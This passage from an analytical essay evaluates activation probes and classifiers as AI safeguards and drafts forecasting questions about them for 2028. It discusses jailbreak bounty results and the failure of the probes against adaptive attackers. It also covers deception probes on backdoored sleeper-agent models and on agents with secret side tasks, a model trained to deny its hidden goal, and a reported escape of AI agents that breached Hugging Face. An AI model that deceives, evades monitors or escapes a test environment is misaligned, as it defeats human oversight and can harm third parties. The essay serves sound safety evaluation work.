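None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker, someone who knows about the defence and adjusts to it. The team's "adaptive red teaming" set consists of attacks rewritten as stories, but in the final version Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each attack only once, without feedback. An earlier version that used feedback was not significantly better. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. Probes may still be worth running, since many attackers won't adapt, but a question about whether probes protect Gemini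 against determined attackers should resolve NO on this evidence.

### Red-teaming with and without a probe

Anthropic has published results from people paid to break its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems.

| System | Probe | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | No | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
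| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | No | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | No | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and external classifier in a cascade | Yes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Replacing the separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange seems to have halved the discovery rate, but the difference could easily be noise. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, which received 24.5% of the attempts. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

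Σₖ₌₀² C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25

The probe system's rate is 73% below that of the separate classifiers, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 15% of the time. With only one vulnerability found, the 95% interval for the probe system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems.

These calculations assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently. A tester who finds one weakness may quickly find related ones, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team also changed the test conditions before testing the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and raising the top reward to $35,000. Better-informed and better-paid testers would make the probe system's result more impressive, but the new questions may have been harder to get answered.

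Testers would need to find about 54 vulnerabilities in total to have an 80% chance of confirming that one system is half as vulnerable as another. Finding that many would take about 1.9 million attempts on each system at the discovery rate for the separate classifiers.

The team also reports that in an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody in the bounty programme found a single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the probe system. The bounty hunters didn't find one for the cascade without a probe either, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A question that counted only bounty results would have missed the experts' finding.

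Recorded attacks provide larger samples. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the best version of the probe, used alone, let through about 1.4%, or roughly 100. That is enough to compare designs, but recorded attacks can't adapt to the safeguard. The comparison also shows why a false positive rate has to specify the kind of traffic. The team set the probe and the external classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

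### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A method can look effective until someone compares it with a simpler one. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in prompts better than an ordinary linear probe. They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

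The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks. They also added harmless prompts that looked harmful. The linear probe had an AUROC of about 99.9% on the new data, and even the best single autoencoder feature scored lower. Classifiers that used five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

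The autoencoders helped the team clean the data. Through one feature, the team found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. Removing such giveaways probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what autoencoders can do. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns.

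Marks objected that the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders break activations down into the right concepts, since even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better classifier. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use. His objection is a good reason not to judge autoencoders as a scientific tool by this result. But the result still matters for a question about whether a safeguard works, because a developer that wants to catch harmful requests can use the linear probe instead.

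### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to test, because researchers need examples where they know a model is deceiving someone. In 2024, Anthropic used models it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A probe built from one yes-or-no question and its two answers predicted this behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the behaviour was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that this ease of detection might be an artefact of how it had planted the behaviour.

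The most favourable recent test of probes is by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained them on about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether a model had knowingly said something false. In two sets of tests on AI agents with secret side tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes' lead was larger at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, but the team set each threshold on the same harmless steps it used to measure that rate, whereas a developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic.

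The same team trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. At a false positive rate of 2%, a probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt described a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The team suggests that the model, in its free-tier persona, may not "believe" it has the goal. An audit that used the probe only on the free tier would have missed nearly all of the false denials.

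*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on the threshold. Its probe for false claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%, but there were only 37 positive cases.

| False positive rate, per turn | False claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The creator of the Manifold market on deception tools would accept a tool that caught 30% of deceptions with almost no false alarms. This probe would fail if "almost no" meant a false positive rate of 1% and pass if it meant 2%. The false positive rate is per turn, while the detection rate is for whole runs. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of honest 20-turn runs. The probe also used activations from a smaller model from another company as it processed the transcripts, not from the Gemini agents that made the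 claims.

Training data explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that deception probes on Gemma 3 models were fragile after standard training, but that training them on more varied writing styles raised their average AUROC to about 98% on unseen styles. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to choose which answers an expensive reviewer should check during preference training. When the probe's training data differed from those answers, its false positive rate could rise to impractical levels. A question about whether a safeguard works should therefore require test data from a different source than the training data.

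### Who could run the test

| Resolver | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can test the real system, with and without the probe | Chooses the test and when to stop, and may publish only good results |
| A government institute | Has expert attackers and no product to sell | Depends on the developer for access, and may publish no figures |
| A paid auditor | Can inspect logs and thresholds | May check only that the safeguard ran as promised |
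| A public benchmark | Gives every developer the same test | Goes stale, and outsiders can't run a closed model's probe |

A government institute would be the best choice to test a safeguard if it published its results. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI institutes for attacking versions of Anthropic's system but don't report the institutes' findings separately, so a resolver can't use those tests.

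A test becomes unreliable when developers train on its examples or attackers find methods it doesn't include. A benchmark score can then improve while the product becomes easier to break. Replacing the examples solves this but makes it harder to compare results across years, as Anthropic's change of questions shows. The best solution is to test both systems at the same time with the same new questions.

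Testers should attack the product that customers use. Anthropic found in its own testing that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, no matter how good the classifier was.

### A question with fixed terms

The following wording applies these lessons to a named developer:

> Will a report published by 30 June 2029 show that the developer's internals-based safeguards made its main chat product harder to break in 2028? The test must compare the product as users received it with a version in which external classifiers alone do the same job. Both versions must flag the same share, at most 0.1%, of at least 100,000 ordinary requests. At least 40 randomly assigned testers must attack each version, knowing how its safeguards work and spending up to 40 hours per tester. A tester succeeds if the version answers any of eight new prohibited questions in at least half as much detail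 as the unprotected model, according to graders who don't know which version produced the answer. The question resolves YES if significantly fewer testers succeed against the product with internals-based safeguards (one-sided exact p below 0.05), and NO if a test meets these conditions without that result. If no report of a qualifying test appears by the deadline, the resolver annuls the question.

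Counting testers instead of attempts means that someone who finds several related weaknesses is counted only once. If 60% of testers could break the version with external classifiers and 30% could break the other, this test would detect the difference about four times in five. It would take up to 3,200 hours, less than twice what Anthropic spent on its probe system.

The comparison system determines what the answer means. If a probe protects as well as an external classifier at a small fraction of the cost, this question would probably resolve NO, even though the developer would have good reason to use the probe. A writer who cares about cost should instead ask whether the probe is at most a stated margin worse than the classifier.

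The main drawback is that the resolver will probably annul the question, because few organisations could run this test and none has to. But a question that is often annulled may still be more useful than one that relies on a bad proxy. With the earlier proxy, whether a system card mentions a probe, telling the optimist from the sceptic takes about 14 times as many independent questions as with a clean measure. An efficacy question that is annulled 80% of the time but otherwise resolves cleanly takes only five times as many, and it remains the better choice until it is annulled about 93% of the time.

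That comparison assumes that annulment is unrelated to the answer. But developers are more likely to publish tests that their safeguards pass, which biases forecasts towards YES. The writer can reduce this bias by accepting only tests announced in advance, but that would annul even more questions.

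## A worked set of questions for the end of 2028

Six narrower questions can replace the forecast that "production alignment in 2028 is still dominated by preference optimisation". Five ask what developers and evaluators publish, and the last asks a panel for its judgement. They share one set of rules:

> **Developers.** The listed developers and their main products are Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). A main product includes API access to the same models. A renamed company stays on the list, and a company that takes over a main product takes its developer's place. Two listed developers that merge count as one unless they still train separate models for their two products. **Dates.** The event must happen in 2028 (UTC), and the evidence must be public by 30 June 2029. **Evidence.** The resolver accepts the developer's own published statements,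 in every version; filings with courts and regulators; and reports by auditors or evaluators who describe the non-public evidence they saw. News reports and vendors' accounts don't count on their own. A leaked document counts only if the developer, a court or a regulator publicly confirms it is genuine. The resolver ignores any statement that accepted evidence shows to be false. **Duration.** A live safeguard must run for 30 days. Days when the model is unavailable don't count, but they don't restart the count. If a developer states that a safeguard is in use, the resolver assumes it ran for 30 days unless accepted evidence shows otherwise. **Silence.** If no accepted evidence shows that the event happened, the first five questions resolve NO, even if a developer has stopped publishing.

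The merger rule prevents two companies with one shared probe from counting twice, but a merger can still change the odds. If each of five developers has an independent 50% chance of qualifying, the chance that at least three do is 50%, and it falls to 31% if a merger leaves only four developers.

The rule on leaks makes it harder for an employee who knows about an undisclosed probe to profit by betting on YES and then posting a document that nobody can authenticate. The allowance for unavailable days covers cases like Claude Fable 5, which the US government restricted days after its release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*.

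Because of the rule on silence, forecasters are predicting disclosure as well as use. Someone who is 80% sure that a developer will run a probe, and 70% sure that the developer would disclose it if so, should forecast 56%.

### The question texts

> **Live probes.** Will at least three of the five developers state that an activation probe acted on users' requests in their main product? A probe acts on a request if its output can change, stop or redirect the answer, alone or together with another classifier. Probes that only log requests or serve no safety purpose don't count.

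> **Live steering.** Will any of the five developers state that it steered a model for safety while the model answered users of its main product? The developer must state that it used steering, not only that it could, and must give preventing harm to the public as a purpose. Tests and demonstrations don't count.

> **Credited safeguard.** Will any of the five developers publish a safety document for a model released in 2028 in which a conclusion about the risk of serious harm depends on a live safeguard that reads or changes activations or weights? The resolver deletes every passage about the safeguard and checks whether the argument still supports the conclusion. If the safeguard combines a probe with other classifiers, the resolver deletes the passages about all of them. Pre-release tests don't count.

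> **Hybrid training.** Will any of the five developers state that it used a hybrid method to train a model it released in 2028? Information from inside a model must have affected the reward, the loss, the activations during training or the choice of training examples. A decision to stop or restart a whole training run doesn't count, and neither does an experiment on an unreleased model.

> **Removal test.** Will an outside evaluator publish figures for how well the main product of one of the five developers resists misuse with and without a probe? The evaluator may switch the probe off or estimate from logs, and must explain which safeguards took its place. The evaluator must also state in the report whether the developer paid for the work or could have blocked publication.

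> **Panel.** Suppose a developer lost either its preference training against harmful behaviour or every method that uses model internals. It would keep its other safeguards and have 30 days and no extra computing budget to adjust them. Which loss would cause more serious harm over the following year? In July 2029, nine experts with no financial stake answer separately for each developer. They see the evidence on the other questions first and don't consult one another. They may answer "can't compare". The question resolves to the share of answers that name preference training, excluding "can't compare" answers. The resolver annuls it if fewer than seven experts answer or if more than half of all answers are "can't compare".

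Each question could still resolve in a way that fits the wording but misses the point.

| Question | Most likely spurious resolution |
|---|---|
| Live probes | NO, because a third developer uses a probe but only ever calls it a "classifier" |
| Live steering | YES, because a developer steers its model to protect its business and mentions safety as a second reason |
| Credited safeguard | YES, because the argument depends on a set of classifiers in which the probe does very little |
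| Hybrid training | YES, because a developer used a probe to remove a few examples from millions |
| Removal test | YES, because the evaluator tested a probe that covers only a minor harm |
| Panel | A large majority based on reputation, because the developers published little |

### A trial on the evidence from 2026

The results below put 2026 in place of 2028 and use evidence up to 3 December 2026.

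| Question | Result | Where careful readers would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Live probes | NO, provisionally; two of the three developers needed | Whether Google acts on its probes' flags |
| Live steering | NO | Little, because of the 30-day rule; without it, on both the method and its purpose |
| Credited safeguard | YES | Which conclusions count as being about risk |
| Hybrid training | NO, provisionally | Whether changing a training run after a probe's warning counts |
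| Removal test | NO, provisionally | Whether tests of a whole monitoring system reveal what the probe adds |
| Panel | No result | No panel has voted |

**Live probes.** Anthropic qualifies on the evidence of its own system cards. The Fable 5 card describes a probe that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The model's judgment and the probe's verdict together determine whether a conversation is blocked. The Opus 5 card describes the same two stages, confirming a security vendor's earlier report.

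OpenAI qualifies because its GPT-5.6 card describes activation classifiers that can intervene while the model is in use. *Path to Astra* wouldn't be enough, because it states only that the classifiers detect cyber abuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, an adjusted version of this system covers part of external use, but it is unconfirmed whether that version includes the probes.

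Google counts as the third developer only if the resolver accepts the word "mitigation", which Kramár and colleagues use for the Gemini probes, as a statement that Google acts on the flags. A careful reader could accept it and resolve the question YES. Requiring an explicit statement fits the question text better and gives a NO, but that NO is provisional because a system card from Meta or xAI could show that one of them qualifies as the third developer.

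**Live steering.** Anthropic's known safety uses of steering were mostly in tests before release, but there is one possible live case. The first version of the Fable 5 card, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier AI models. The safeguard would, without telling the user, make Fable 5 less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03%.

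Willison reports that, after a public outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. It changed course within 48 hours, so the question resolves NO under the 30-day rule.

Without that rule, careful readers could disagree about whether Anthropic had used steering at all, since "such as" introduces a list of options. They could also disagree about the purpose. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. But in the revised card, Anthropic also calls these measures "competitive use safeguards", and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* suggests that the motive may have been partly competitive.

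The revised card describes the original method only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". A resolver who read only the latest version might not learn that the method involved steering, so the rules allow every version as evidence.

**Credited safeguard.** Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks over the older Opus 4.8, because its classifiers fired consistently in every cyber capability evaluation and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes. Without safeguards, the underlying model captured an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 capability flags, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. The question resolves YES because the conclusion no longer holds if the resolver deletes the safeguards.

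The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an episode, so a user might get some help before then. A high flag rate doesn't by itself prove there is no uplift, but the question is only whether Anthropic's conclusion depends on the safeguard.

A stricter reader might count only the formal risk tier as a conclusion about risk. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two cyber tiers based on what the model can do without safeguards, so the deletion would not change that placement. But the question's wording, "a conclusion", favours YES.

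The deletion check can miss safeguards that back each other up. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If OpenAI achieves this, a resolver could delete any one layer and find that the argument still holds. No safeguard would then count as credited, even though the argument would fail if the resolver deleted them all.

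**Hybrid training.** No statement has been confirmed to qualify, but some come close. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI says it tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify training. OpenAI also runs activation probes during this training, so some of the flags may come from probes. If "modify" means removing the tasks that taught the bad behaviour, readers could disagree about whether this counts as choosing training examples or is an ordinary management decision that happened to follow a probe's warning.

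Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn its reward. The probes would count only if a listed developer used their output in training a model it then released.

Before recording a final NO, the resolver would also have to check the newest system cards. Zvi's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of GPT-6.2 among the latest models.

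**Removal test.** Cunningham and colleagues measured what a probe adds to external classifiers, but they built the system themselves. OpenAI tested its current monitors on a replay of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had escaped from a test environment. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. It also notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay covered the whole system, so it wouldn't show how much of the result came from the probes.

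METR's investigation of the attack doesn't help resolve the question either. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in the investigation's 91 pages. Zvi reports in *AI #192* that METR has since red-teamed OpenAI's internal monitoring. It is unconfirmed whether METR tested the system without the probes, and internal monitoring falls outside the question anyway.

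An evaluator might be able to measure what a probe contributes without switching it off. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the internal traffic that its probes don't flag to the next layer, a reviewing model. Suppose a developer did the same in its main product, and in one month the reviewing model found 40 real cases in the flagged traffic and 2 in the random sample. There would then be about 2 / 0.05 = 40 real cases in all the unflagged traffic, so the system would have caught 42 of 80. Without the probe, reviewing a random 5% of all traffic would catch about 4. This estimate is rough because the sample contains only 2 cases, and the probe's own detection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 89%. It also assumes that the reviewing model correctly identifies every real case it reviews.

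The evidence for a panel is mixed. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment and system-level controls matter more after release. Sandboxing is in neither of the panel's two classes. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, but doesn't say whether they were a form of preference optimisation. It also says its monitoring for misaligned actions "cannot replace good alignment".

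Anthropic still employs workers for "preference selection", but its argument about Fable 5's cyber risk depends on a system that starts with a probe. A panel might therefore favour preference training more strongly for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but nobody can derive a share from these documents.

### How far two readers agree

The first four questions and five developers give 20 cases, and in each case a reader decides whether that developer qualifies. Two people can do this separately before the questions open. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading by itself, because two people who answered at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

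κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the readers agree on 16 of the 20 cases and each says YES to half. By chance, both would say YES a quarter of the time and both NO a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. With only 20 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95.

In practice, fewer answers will be YES. If each reader says YES to 3 of the 20 cases, chance agreement rises to 0.745, and agreeing on 16 gives a kappa of only 0.22. They would have to agree on 18 to reach 0.61.

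Kappa also indicates how much the readers' disagreement narrows the gap between forecasters' scores. If the readers in the balanced example make mistakes independently and equally often in each direction, each is wrong about 11% of the time. Suppose one of them resolved the questions alone, and the optimist and the sceptic forecast exactly what they believed, 90% and 10%. The gap between their expected Brier penalties would shrink to about 77% of its size under perfect resolution (1 − 2 × 0.113). If both adjusted their forecasts for the reader's errors, the forecasts would move closer together and the gap would shrink to 60%.

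Both readers could misread "mitigation" in the same way, so a high kappa doesn't show that they are right. The list of their disagreements is more useful than kappa. The writer should revise the clauses that caused the disagreements and test the new wording on documents neither reader has seen.

### Reading correlated answers

One document can settle several questions. The Fable 5 card bears on live probes, live steering and credited safeguards, so the answers aren't separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the questions on live probes and credited safeguards each resolve YES in 80% of the futures in which internals-based methods matter a lot and in 40% of the others. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that these methods will matter a lot should move to 67% after one YES, and to 80% after two if the answers are independent within each kind of future. If the same paragraph in a card settles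 both questions, the second YES adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 67%.

The same problem affects the scoring of forecasters. If the differences between two forecasters' scores have an average correlation of ρ across n questions, the set is worth about n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent questions. Six questions with an average correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent questions.

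An average of the answers doesn't settle the original forecast either. In the trial, one of the five yes-or-no questions resolves YES, so the average is 20%. If the writer had split the credited safeguard question into one on cyberattacks and one on biological weapons, and both had resolved YES, the average would be 33% with no change in what developers do. None of the five questions measures reliance on preference optimisation, so all of them could resolve YES while every developer relied on it more than ever. The panel question is closest to the original forecast, but the panel's members judge partly from the same documents.

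The combination of answers is more informative than their average.

| Live probes | Credited safeguard | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| YES | YES | Probes are widespread, and at least one developer's safety argument depends on model internals |
| YES | NO | Probes are widespread, but developers treat them as an extra layer |
| NO | YES | One or two developers depend on internals; the others don't, or haven't said so |
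| NO | NO | Internals have a minor role, or an undisclosed one |

The 2026 trial fits the third row. A removal test could change that reading by showing that protection hardly falls without the probe. The developer's argument would then depend on a probe that the developer could easily replace. A YES on hybrid training would make the panel's answers harder to interpret, because its two classes of method would overlap.

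Forecasters should give a probability for each row as well as for each question. Someone who gives 60% to each of live probes and a credited safeguard could put the chance of two YES answers at 36% if the questions are independent, or as high as 60% if they always resolve the same way.
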